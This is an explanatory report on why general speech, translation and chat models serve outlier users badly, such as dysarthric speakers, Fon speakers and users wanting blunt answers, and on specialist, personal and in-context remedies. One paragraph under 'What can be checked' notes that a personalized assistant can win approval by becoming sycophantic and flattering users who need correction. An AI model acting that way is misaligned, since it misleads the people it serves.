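# Personalized versus universal models for users far from the training distribution

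## Users whom general models serve badly, and the ways to serve them

Most speech recognizers, translation tools and chat assistants are general models, which use the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for every user. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of recordings or text, and the mix of voices, languages and tastes in that collection is the model's training distribution. The model usually works well for people who resemble the bulk of that collection, but it often works much worse for outlier users, whose speech, language or preferences are rare in it. Developers can respond by improving the general model, by building a separate model for a group or a language, or by adapting a model to one person.

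Three outlier users serve as recurring examples. One has dysarthria, a disorder of the movements that produce speech, and wants to dictate messages. Another speaks Fon (also called Fongbe), a language of Benin, and wants an assistant that works in it. The third writes ordinary English but wants short, blunt answers, whereas most people would pick the longer and warmer of two drafts.

### How a good average can hide a failure

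Training lowers the average error over the training data. Suppose, to keep things simple, that this error is the share of words a recognizer gets wrong, and that of every 1,000 speakers 990 have typical speech and 10 have dysarthria. The recognizer gets 5% of words wrong for the 990 and 60% for the 10. Its average error is

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 60% = 5.55%.

Halving the errors of the ten dysarthric speakers lowers the average error rate to 5.25%, and so does cutting everyone else's error rate from 5% to 4.7%. The two improvements count equally in the average, and the second may well be easier to achieve because data from typical speakers are plentiful. Dysarthric speakers make up an even smaller share of the real population. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) cites an estimate that dysarthria affects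 170 people in 100,000. At that rate, a recognizer that got every word wrong for dysarthric speakers and 5% of words wrong for everyone else would have an average error rate of about 5.2%.

Scarce data worsen the problem. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, note that OpenAI's widely used speech recognizer, Whisper, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. From 2008 to 2023, the largest public English collection of dysarthric speech suitable for standardized training and testing held 22 hours from 16 speakers. Over the same years, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of five for speakers without dysarthria but only three for speakers with it, so the ratio between the two groups' error rates grew. How well other people's recordings can make up for the shortage depends on how similar the speakers are, which is the subject of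 the next section.

### Counting errors in a transcript

The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). It compares the transcript with the words the person actually said:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S counts substituted words, D deleted words, I inserted words, and N the words spoken. Zheng and colleagues give a short example. The speaker says "how do you spell exercise", which is five words. One recognizer returns "how do you feel exercise", with a single substitution, so its WER is 1/5, or 20%. Another returns "how to spell exercise". It has replaced "do" with "to" and dropped "you", so its WER is 2/5, or 40%. The second transcript is plainly the more useful one. On a separate measure of preserved meaning it scored 90%, against 42% for the first.

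The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters, and suits languages whose words are very long or have no spaces between them. If spaces count as characters, the two transcripts above have CERs of 12% and 20%.

Either rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. In Alsayegh and Masood's tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence, a WER of about 50,000%. They therefore capped each utterance's error rate at 100% before averaging, as Zheng and colleagues do.

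### Dysarthric speech

Dysarthria occurs when damage or disease in the nervous system impairs control of the speech muscles. Common causes are cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Consonants become imprecise, vowels shift, the voice may sound nasal or flat, and speech may be very slow or very fast. The disorder does not affect the speaker's choice of words, so each utterance has a definite sentence to recover.

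Severity has no single scale, so "severe" may mean different things in different studies. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, gathers recordings from people with speech disorders. Certified speech-language pathologists grade some of the recordings on several dimensions, each from 1 to 7, with 7 the most severe. *Beyond Intelligibility* (2026) uses five of these dimensions: imprecise consonants, inappropriate silence, intelligibility, monopitch and naturalness. Grades can differ between dimensions. In the project's data, *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) shows intelligibility grades bunched at level 1, minimal impairment, while naturalness grades spread more evenly. Not all collections use expert judges. *XPPG-PCA* (2025) includes a set of speakers whom 35 inexperienced listeners scored from 1 to 100, with background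 babble added to make the task harder. Expert grading is also expensive, and *Something from Nothing* (2026) reports that labels differ so much between collections that predicting severity across them is extremely hard.

With that caution, the benchmark by Alsayegh and Masood, first released in December 2025, gives an unusually clear breakdown by severity. On 17 and 18 September 2025, they sent eight commercial services 732 utterances of at least three words from TORGO, a public collection with eight dysarthric speakers. Four of the services were conventional recognizers, and four were multimodal language models, which accept audio as well as text. The test was speaker-independent, meaning nobody adapted the systems to these voices.

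| Severity label in TORGO | Speakers | Lowest WER | Highest WER | Utterances with no errors, all services pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.2% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 42.7% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9.9% |

Typical speech usually gives a word error rate (WER) below 5%, so speakers with mild dysarthria already get roughly normal service. For severe dysarthria, the best system got half the words wrong. GPT-4o transcribed "Usually minus several buttons" as what looks like Welsh, and it returned fluent text in a language other than English for 38 of the 284 severe utterances. A written instruction to transcribe the English verbatim cut its WER on severe speech from 60.1% to 52.9%, but the same instruction did not help the Gemini models on severe speech.

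Eight speakers is a very small sample, and the severity labels come with the collection instead of from a standard clinical assessment. Two speakers labeled severe had WERs of 49.3% and 77.5%, averaged over the eight services. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Moure, Pokel and colleagues, May 2026) compared 25 recent systems on 11,218 clinician-graded recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project, and the best reached a WER of 13.4% without any tuning. That is far lower than on TORGO, but much of the difference probably comes from the speakers, since many of the project's recordings are at the mild end for intelligibility. Within this data, error still rose sharply with severity in every model, most steeply past level 2 for speakers with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

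### Languages with little text

A language is low-resource when little digital text or speech exists for a model to learn from. The number of speakers is a poor predictor of this. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) contrasts two West African languages: Hausa, which has BBC and Voice of America news services, and Fongbe, which has a minimal digital footprint.

The main reference for breadth of coverage is *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025), a benchmark whose simplest task, translating single words to and from English, covers more than 2,700 languages. The best of six open models, Llama-3.1-8B, translated 14.0% of words correctly into English, averaged over languages, and the best result from English was 3.6%. Llama scored 50.0% on Spanish into English, 5.4% on Mossi and 3.0% on Kabyle. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia documents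 in a language, so raising a score by a fixed amount means multiplying the amount of text. Noisy dictionaries may partly explain some of the lowest scores. The models are also small by current standards and date from 2023 and 2024.

Recent commercial models do far better, at least in European languages. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages, scoring each from 0 to 100 on whether it kept to the rules and reached the goal. GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 in English and 92.0 in Maltese, a language of about half a million speakers. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 84.4 in English to 75.6 in Maltese. The open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly fell much further. GLM-5.2 went from 65.6 to 45.4 and Mistral Large 3 from 54.6 to 12.3. Across languages, the amount of crawled web text correlated strongly with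 the open models' scores (0.72, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking) and hardly at all with those of the two commercial systems. Each language had only one run, so small differences mean little, but the open models' drops are large. They affect the choice of remedy because a group that wants to build its own model usually has to start from open weights.

Outside Europe, even the strong commercial models perform worse. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) sends texts through a sequence of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on high-resource sequences and 79.4 on low-resource ones, while the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 79.0 to 27.8. On one of the tests in *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.9 in English and 81.7 in low-resource languages. *LoWAgent* (2026) tests models that carry out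 tasks on websites, and reports a drop of 15.6% for GPT-6 Luna in Urdu.

In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five recent models the same articles in 18 languages, including Fon, and asked the same questions in English, so that only the language of the article changed. With English articles, the answers scored 0.456 on average, on a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Scores fell by 0.063 for the best-resourced class of languages other than English in the study and by 0.104 for the poorest class, whose only member was Fon. The drop for Portuguese was 0.061, more than half as large as the drop for Fon. A language's resources were the most consistent predictor of the drop, but an imperfect one, since scores fell less for Swahili than for Portuguese. The models always answered in English, and Chang and Bafna found that models produce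 words in a low-resource language less reliably than they understand them, so the gap is probably wider for someone who wants replies in Fon.

Even if models were equally accurate in every language, some languages would cost more to use. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and providers bill by the token. Hakimov and colleagues counted about 1.4 tokens per word in English and 3.0 in Maltese. Across all their models, the median non-English language cost 31% more to run than English and scored 10% lower.

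### Preferences that most people do not share

Users who want blunt answers lose out in a different way. Developers commonly fit assistants to human taste with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between answers to predict which one they will prefer. If nine people in ten choose the warmer draft, a single reward model for everyone scores that draft higher, and an assistant that maximizes the score will produce warm drafts every time. The one user in ten who prefers blunt drafts never gets one, but average satisfaction still looks high because the other nine are content. More data would not fix this, because the reward model has already learned the majority's taste correctly; its scores would need to depend on who is asking.

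### Four options

Developers train or tune a specialist model for a group of users or one language. A personal model has weights tuned on a single user's data. Developers usually make both by fine-tuning a general model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. In-context personalization leaves all weights unchanged and adds examples or facts about the user to the model's input, sometimes as a short stored description called a user profile.

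| Option | Data it needs | What changes in the model | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | More speech, text or choices from under-represented people, added to the common pool | The shared weights, for every user | The developer |
| Specialist model | Data from many members of one group, or text and speech in one language | The weights of a version that the group shares | A company, university or community body that gathers the data and trains the model |
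| Personal model | One user's recordings, writing or choices | Weights, or a small added set, for that user alone | The user supplies the data; a provider trains and stores a version for each person |
| In-context personalization | A few examples or a user profile | Nothing; only the input differs | The user or the application, which must supply the material whenever the model runs |

The options combine easily, and a specialist recognizer can be the starting point for a personal one. The last column matters as much as the others. Alsayegh and Masood point out that collecting recordings from each speaker is often impractical or burdensome, and the people who would gain most from a personal recognizer may be those who find an hour of reading aloud hardest.

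### What can be checked

The right transcript of dictation is what the speaker said, so a person with dysarthria, or a listener who knows their voice, can check the model's output against it. If fine-tuning goes wrong, the word error rate on fresh recordings goes up and somebody can notice. A sentence can have many good translations, but a competent reader of both languages can still catch a false one.

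An answer fitted to someone's preferences often has no reference to check it against. The usual evidence that the fitting worked is the user's approval, which looks the same whether the user likes the answer because it is blunt and correct or because it agrees with a mistaken belief. A personal language model can therefore gain approval while becoming more sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering a user who needed correction or a balanced answer.

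## When other people's data helps an unusual user

A user who has recorded ten sentences gives a speech recognizer little to learn from. Other people's recordings can help, but only to the extent that the speakers sound alike. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied a simpler version of this trade-off, in which a model has to learn a single number about each user. In that version, they can calculate exactly when using other people's data helps.

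### Three estimates of one number

Suppose a speech recognizer estimates the usual length of a speaker's pauses between words. The speaker's true value lies at distance d from the population mean, and the average of d² over all speakers is the population variance, τ². The recognizer has n measurements from this speaker, each with random noise of variance σ², so their average has error variance v = σ²/n.

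The recognizer can treat the speaker as average and use the population mean, in which case its squared error is d² however much the speaker records. It can use the speaker's own average and ignore everybody else, with an expected squared error of v. Or it can blend the two, with weight w on the speaker's own average and 1 − w on the population mean. The blend's error is then w times the noise in the speaker's average plus 1 − w times the distance to the population mean. The noise is zero on average, so the cross term drops out when the error is squared and averaged:

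expected squared error of the blend = w²v + (1 − w)²d².

If d² takes its average value, τ², the weight that makes this error smallest is

w = τ² / (τ² + v).

The weight on the speaker's own data rises as the speaker records more and as speakers differ more. The blend's error, averaged over all speakers, is τ²v/(τ² + v), which is lower than both τ² and v.

An individual speaker may still do worse. The blend is more accurate than the speaker's own data only if w²v + (1 − w)²d² < v. Moving w²v to the right and dividing by 1 − w gives (1 − w)d² < (1 + w)v, and substituting the formula for w reduces this to

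d² < 2τ² + v.

Now take τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and n = 4, so that v = 1 and w = 1/2.

| Estimate | Typical user (d = 0.5) | Outlier user (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 0.25 | 9 |
| User's data alone | 1 | 1 |
| Blend | 0.31 | 2.5 |

The blend halves the average error across the population, from 1 to 0.5, but multiplies the outlier's error by 2.5. It increases the error for speakers beyond d = 1.73, who make up about one in twelve if speakers' values follow a bell curve.

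The more measurements a speaker has given, the closer to the population they must be for the blend to help. At d = 2, the blend helps after one measurement, makes no difference after two, and does harm from the third onward, though the harm eventually fades because the blend puts less and less weight on the population. At d = 3, the speaker's own data alone are better from the first measurement.

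### Limiting the harm to outliers

Using some of other people's data would help even the outlier at d = 3. With a weight of 0.9 on their own data, their error would be 0.9, slightly below the 1 they get alone. They are harmed when the weight is chosen to suit the average user. But the right weight depends on d, which nobody knows in advance, and a speaker whose few measurements look extreme may be an ordinary speaker measured on an unusual day.

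Efron and Morris (1971) proposed a compromise that does not require knowing d. It uses the blend but caps how far the estimate can move from the person's own data. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, give the rule in a form that fits the example, where v = 1. Let x be the user's own average, measured from the population mean. If |x| is at most k(τ² + 1), the estimate is the ordinary blend. Beyond that point, the estimate is x moved toward the mean by k. With k = 0.7, the outlier's expected error falls from 2.5 to about 1.4, while the average over all users rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. For users even farther out, the error levels off near 1 + k², or 1.49, whereas the ordinary blend's error grows without limit.

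In the best-known test, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each to predict their averages for the rest of the 1970 season. A blend that put 79% of the weight on the group's average cut the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01. They chose to include Roberto Clemente because he was an exceptionally good hitter. He had started at .400, and the blend predicted .290, but he hit .346. With a cap on how far the blend could move a prediction from the player's own average, the prediction for Clemente was .351.

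The cap also reduced the largest possible expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, on a scale where predicting from the player's own average has an expected error of 1. It kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error. But a cap that protects real outliers also makes predictions worse for people whose early data are misleading. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then hit .316. The plain blend had raised his prediction to .244, while the capped version raised it only to .218.

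Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, called this the Clemente problem and warned that a low total error can conceal poor results on unusual cases. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, traced it to the assumption that people follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. They replaced the bell curve with distributions that allow for more extremes, which weakens the pull toward the mean for exceptional players. One such model predicted .314 for Clemente and lowered the mean squared error over all players by 5%. However, the model with the lowest error predicted .291 for him, practically the same as the original blend. It is hard to tell which model is best from only 18 players.

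### A group first, then a person

A more promising change is to replace the population with people who resemble the outlier, such as speakers with the same disorder at a similar severity. Suppose the group's mean is at distance 1 from the outlier and its members vary as much as before, so w is still 1/2. The blend's error falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which is half the error of using the outlier's own data alone and a fifth of the error of blending with the whole population. This supports tuning a model first to a group and then to a person. A later section describes a four-way experiment on dysarthric speech that tests this order.

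The calculation assumes that the group's mean is known exactly. If developers estimate it from G other members with four measurements each, the outlier's error becomes 0.5 + 0.5/G. With ten members the error is 0.55, and with one it is 1, no better than using the outlier's own data alone. To help, a group has to be similar enough to the user to be relevant and large enough to give a good estimate of its mean.

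In *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020) found the same trade-off for models in general. They derived an upper bound on how much worse a trained model is than the best one for a given user. If the model is trained on that user alone, the bound shrinks with the square root of the user's number of examples. If it is trained on everyone, the bound shrinks with the square root of the much larger pooled number, but it also includes a discrepancy term that more data from other people cannot remove. This term, which plays the role of d, measures how differently the same model can perform on the user and on the pool.

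They then studied three compromises. The first sorts users into clusters by assigning each user to whichever of several models makes the fewest errors on their data, retraining each model on its users' data, and repeating both steps. The second trains a model for each user on their own examples plus a sample of everyone else's, with an adjustable weight. The third averages the predictions of a shared model and a personal one. In simulations with 100 users, clustering did best when each user had very few examples, and averaging predictions did best when each had many.

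They also tested the methods on handwritten characters from 3,400 people. A single shared model recognized 84.3% of characters, and a pair of cluster models recognized 89.1%. Further fine-tuning on each writer raised these figures to 90.0% and 90.2%. Grouping therefore improved accuracy by almost five points for writers without a personal model, but by only 0.2 points for those who got one. The toy model predicts this when users have plenty of their own data. These figures are averages over writers, so the most unusual writers may have gained more or less.

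Another way to blend is to penalize a personal model for moving away from the shared one. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) trains each user's model to minimize its error on that user's data plus λ/2 times the squared distance between its weights and the shared weights. At λ = 0 the model learns from the user's data alone, and as λ grows it approaches the shared model. For the single number in the toy model, this gives exactly the blend above if λ = v/τ². Compared with methods designed to make a shared model fairer, Ditto reduced the variance in accuracy between devices by about 10%, with similar or better average accuracy.

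### Negative transfer

Training on other people's data can make a model worse for its intended user than leaving those data out, which researchers call negative transfer. In the toy model, this happens to every user with d² above 2τ² + v. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to filter out unrelated data. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) covers about fifty remedies, including ways to estimate how similar two sources of data are.

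An ideal method would use other people's data when it helps and otherwise do no worse than training on the user's data alone. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, designed methods that pull each user's estimate toward a shared center but tolerate a minority of users who do not belong there. For linear models, *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) extends this work to data in which some directions carry very little information. When other users' data does not help, its method keeps the error rate of separate training. This rate ignores constant factors and some logarithmic ones, so the method could still do modestly worse than separate training.

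*Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2021) shows that, for a given level of difference between users, either pooling everyone or training each user alone achieves the best possible rate. Blending the two can still help, because a comparison of rates ignores constant factors. In the toy model, blending can reduce average error by up to half compared with the better of those methods alone, and a gain of that size would matter a great deal to someone dictating messages.

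Existing clustering methods often ignore cases that fit no cluster, as Okazaki and Kawano (2024) point out in *Multi-task learning via robust regularized clustering with non-convex group penalties*. A person with an uncommon combination of disorders, or a dysarthric speaker of Fon, may have no group similar enough to help.

### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who wants to keep a single general model can train it to minimize the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. This method is called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). The training program keeps a weight for each group, raises that weight when the group's loss (the error score used in training) is high, and updates the model on the weighted losses.

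If a model could learn only one number for everybody, reducing the error for unusual users would greatly increase it for everyone else. Suppose 99% of users have a true value of 0 and 1% have a value of 3. Predicting the population mean, 0.03, gives an average squared error of 0.09, but the minority's error is 8.8. Predicting 1.5 minimizes the worst error, but gives everyone an error of 2.25. A neural network can avoid most of this increase because it can give different outputs for different inputs. Sagawa et al. (2019) improved accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks while keeping average accuracy high (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*).

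Large networks had to be constrained before group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) could improve accuracy in the worst group. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, so no group does worse than the others in training, and the failures appear on new data. Strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early fixed this. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), ordinary training on income data reached only 8% accuracy in the worst group, while group DRO reached 56%.

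In speech recognition, there is also the difficulty that a language with a high loss is not always recognized poorly. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained recognizers on several languages at once with a common speech loss that grows with the length of the recording. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the best-recognized languages. A language with unavoidably high losses can also draw weight away from all the others. Their version of group DRO compares batches of equal duration and slows the growth of weights that are already large. It lowered the error rate of the worst language in all five sets of languages they tried, by up to 47.1%, and the average error rate by up to 32.9%.

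Group DRO requires developers to define the groups beforehand, so an outlier inside a well-served group gets no protection. Giving rare data extra weight can also make the model overfit to corrupted data, which are rare too, as Li and colleagues describe. Defenses that discard unusual updates can also remove informative ones, including those from outlier users.

### Where the toy model stops applying

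A large network can treat users differently instead of simply averaging them. A speech recognizer, for example, receives the audio and can respond to slow, slurred speech differently from fast, clear speech. It also learns from recordings of typical speakers which words exist and which tend to follow one another, and it needs this knowledge to recognize dysarthric speech too. A user can be far from other users in pronunciation but close in vocabulary, so no single d describes the distance.

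*Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) studies a simple statistical model in which users share a small set of useful features, meaning combinations of the raw inputs, but each user weights them differently. With 1,000 inputs and ten features, a user who can borrow the features has to learn roughly ten numbers instead of 1,000. Borrowing works better than learning alone when there are many users, their features are similar, and few users are outliers. The weights can differ widely, so other people's data can help a user whose weights are far from the average, provided that the same features matter to all of them.

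In multilingual models, data from other languages can both help and hurt. *ATLAS* (2025) measured how performance changes as developers add languages to the training mix. Each added language takes up some of the model's capacity, though the effect is mild and a larger model can offset it. Languages also help one another, so each needs somewhat less text of its own. In one calculation, a broader mix made up for a 32% cut in the text per language. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that adding English text need not harm other languages, whereas in the toy model it would pull the shared estimate toward English. This finding holds only if the other languages have enough text in the mix, and Fon does not. The section on specialist models compares training on one language with training on fifty.

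The toy model is most accurate when the input does not reveal who the user is. Mansour and colleagues give an example with two users who supply the same inputs and want opposite labels. A simple rule can serve either user perfectly, but every rule of that type is wrong half the time on their pooled data. The same problem occurs when a phone keyboard suggests the next word after "I live in the state of", since a model without information about the user has to suggest the same state to everyone. It also affects the user who wants blunt answers, because their request may read just like anyone else's.

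## Improving the general model

When a general model improves, outlier users benefit without recording anything or changing any settings. One claim is that scale alone will be enough to help them, because bigger models trained on bigger datasets eventually learn to handle rare voices and languages. A separate claim is that developers must deliberately add these users' data to the general training mix. If scale is enough, a person with dysarthria only has to wait for the next release, but otherwise waiting achieves little until somebody collects the recordings.

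### Adding disordered speech to a large recognizer

*Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024) reports Google's founding experiment on added data. The researchers started from the Universal Speech Model (USM), a recognizer with 2 billion weights. Google had trained it on more than 300 languages, but the data did not represent disordered speech. The model is trained first on very large amounts of unpaired speech and text, then on about 100,000 hours of transcribed speech. Tobin and colleagues repeated the second stage with 1,158 hours of disordered speech added, about 1% of the total.

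The extra recordings came from Google's Project Euphonia, whose participants repeat short phrases, such as commands for home devices. Their conditions included Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome and stuttering, so not all had dysarthria. The training set had 1,246 speakers and the test set 199 others, and no phrase appeared in both. Separating the sets this way meant discarding about 18% of the recordings, but it stopped the recognizer from scoring well by memorizing phrases.

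The researchers also tested how often training should draw on the new recordings. They tried five sampling weights for the new dataset, keeping the weights of the existing datasets fixed relative to one another. The table gives the resulting word error rates.

| Sampling weight of disordered speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Typical US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
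| 0.001 | 9.7% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.01 | 8.2% | 21.9% | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 10.3% | 23.1% | 33.8% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% |

A weight of 0.1 worked best and cut the overall error rate by 33%. Errors fell by about a third at each level of severity, or 17 fewer errors per 100 words for severe speakers and three fewer for mild ones. Severe speakers still had more than four times the error rate of mild speakers. The test set included nobody from the most serious category, profound, so the experiment did not measure how much those speakers would gain.

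At the same weight, error rates did not change for 18 other languages or for two standard sets of audiobook recordings. Typical speakers had no measurable loss, unlike people near the average in the last section's toy model. The recordings had no label to mark which speech was disordered, so the recognizer could presumably tell it apart from typical speech by sound.

Too high a weight increased errors for some of the people it was meant to help. At a weight of 10, speakers with mildly disordered speech had a higher error rate than with no added data. The recognizer had probably trained on the same recordings so often that it learned those voices and phrases instead of disordered speech in general. Developers who give rare groups extra weight, as in the methods of the last section, run the same risk when the group's data are limited.

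People who dictate messages choose their own words, and they speak faster and less precisely than when they repeat a phrase. Tobin and colleagues therefore also tested on more than 1,500 utterances of spontaneous speech from 29 people, three quarters of whom had moderate or severe disorders. The error rate fell by 26%, although the added training data contained only prompted phrases.

### How close this comes to a personal model

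Tobin and colleagues then compared their general model with personal ones on 1,134 of the test utterances. The personal models used an older and much smaller recognizer.

| Recognizer | No disordered speech in training | Disordered speech added | Tuned to each speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (140 million weights) | 38.2% | 26.4% | 11.3% |
| Large (USM, 2 billion weights) | 28.8% | 17.5% | Not tested |

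They report that the added data closed 64% of the gap to personal models. They calculated this by dividing the large recognizer's improvement, from 28.8% to 17.5%, by the distance from 28.8% to 11.3%, but 11.3% is the error rate of the small recognizer's personal version. A personal version of the large one would probably have done better, because it would have started from a lower error rate. If tuning to each speaker had cut its errors by the same proportion as for the small recognizer, its error rate would have been about 8.5%, and the added data would have closed 56% of the gap. For the small recognizer, where all three figures are available, the added data closed 44%.

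The same table allows a rough comparison between using a larger model and adding data. Without any disordered speech in training, the large recognizer made a quarter fewer errors than the small one. The two also differ in design and training data, so size may explain only part of the difference. But when its training included disordered speech, the small recognizer did slightly better than the large one trained without it, despite having a fourteenth of the weights.

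Tobin and colleagues conclude that the improved general model may already be good enough for many people with milder disorders. They conclude that a personal model may still be best for people who have severe disorders or need high accuracy on medical or technical vocabulary. The general model's 31.3% error rate for people with severe disorders supports this second conclusion. But a general model spares people the work of recording their speech, and a personal model can lose accuracy over time, for instance as a progressive disease changes the person's voice.

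The most comparable later test of general models gives little sign that commercial products have made the same gain. Nine months after Tobin and colleagues published, the best of the services that Alsayegh and Masood tested still had an error rate of 51.8% for severe speakers. In the earlier study, Google's recognizer had an error rate of 48.1% before the added training. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different speakers and severity labels, and which companies had trained on disordered speech cannot be determined from error rates alone. Recordings of disordered speech are now easier to obtain. Project Euphonia's consent terms prevent Google from sharing its recordings, but the Speech Accessibility Project, which five technology companies support, shares its recordings with approved applicants.

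### Newer recognizers and less common accents

Accents allow a more direct test of whether outlier users can wait for general models to improve. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English, none of which the recognizers' developers had used in their own evaluations. For each dataset, it measured the gap in word error rate (WER) between a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, and the accent with the highest average WER.

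The gap, averaged over the 16 recognizers, ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish versus southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese-accented versus US English). It shrank significantly over time in only two datasets. In one, the recognizer that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, which covers British and Irish accents, the gap widened again over the latest releases and ended near its average for the whole period.

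With only sixteen systems, a rank correlation between release date and gap has to be about 0.5 or stronger to be statistically significant, so a slow improvement in the other six datasets could have gone undetected. But a slow average improvement would be little help to a user choosing a recognizer today, because individual releases vary so much.

Some later systems were much worse than earlier ones. On short sentences from speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda, Meta's MMS (May 2023) had an error rate 65 points higher than OpenAI's Whisper Large v2 (December 2022). NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen (2025) has an error rate of about 5% on a prominent public leaderboard, but it transcribed one Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say". Whisper Large v2 transcribed that sentence correctly.

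Metzger and colleagues compared accents by averaging the increase in error across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse. In one dataset, the average increase was 11.4 points for Vietnamese-accented English and 3.9 points for US English. The minority accent had the larger average increase in all eight datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

Part of this difference may come from the method. Where error rates are near zero, even a large proportional change amounts to few percentage points. Metzger and colleagues also picked the worst accent in each dataset after seeing the results, which favors accents on which one or two systems failed badly. The collection with the Nkore speakers has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five per background. In another dataset, the US English baseline is a single recording by one of the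 researchers. Still, these problems cannot fully account for a 65-point increase, and for someone dictating a message, the number of wrong words matters more than the proportional change.

### Why a recognizer can get worse unnoticed

Metzger and colleagues trace these losses to the choice of benchmarks. Developers use benchmarks to show progress and to check that a new system has kept the abilities of earlier ones. This check, like a regression test in software, matters most when a developer is pursuing some other goal. Meta built MMS to cover more languages, Carnegie Mellon University built OWSM as an open reproduction of Whisper, and Alibaba built Qwen2-Audio to handle more kinds of audio task. Each team could accept a somewhat higher error rate in English, as long as the loss on standard benchmarks was small.

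The developers always test on mainstream US English, but only 12 of the 61 evaluations in their technical reports used data chosen to include a variety of accents. The reports for MMS and for Meta's later Omnilingual included no such evaluations. A model can therefore become much worse for Nkore speakers and still pass every test its developer runs.

Including some accented speech is not enough if the developer reports only an average. Common Voice, a large public speech collection, has many accents, but Meta scored its MMS model on the whole multilingual corpus, where accented English is a tiny share. Adding languages does not necessarily add accents either. FLEURS, a widely used multilingual benchmark, uses "native" speakers for each language, and its English recordings appear to be mainstream US English.

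This account fits the results, but the study did not test it by giving some developers better benchmarks and comparing what they built. The study also compares models from different companies. MMS was not a new version of Whisper, so people who stayed with Whisper lost nothing when Meta released MMS. The designs differ too. MMS has no separate text decoder to turn sounds into likely sentences, which may explain why it wrote "escr" for "ask her". Metzger and colleagues say they set out to describe the field, not to compare training methods. Their results count against the advice to wait for newer systems, but they cannot show what happens when a developer enlarges a recognizer and changes nothing else.

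### Size compared with language coverage

*PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. It tested 52 speech recognizers on 39 African languages. The recognizers included four sizes and two designs of Omnilingual, which covers more than 1,600 languages. One design uses a language model to write the transcript, and the other converts the sound to text directly.

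| Approximate number of weights | Median WER, with a language model | Median WER, direct |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 40% | 54% |
| 1 billion | 37% | 48% |
| 3 billion | 35% | 43% |
| 7 billion | 34% | 39% |

Making the model about 23 times larger reduced errors by 15% in one design and 28% in the other. Language coverage mattered far more. MMS, the other family with very broad coverage, reached 52% with 1 billion weights. Outside these two families, the model with the lowest character error rate still had a median WER of 96%. Many of the others were not trained on African languages, and 19 of the 52 were trained only on English. The smallest Omnilingual models were therefore useful starting points in languages where much larger recognizers produced almost nothing usable.

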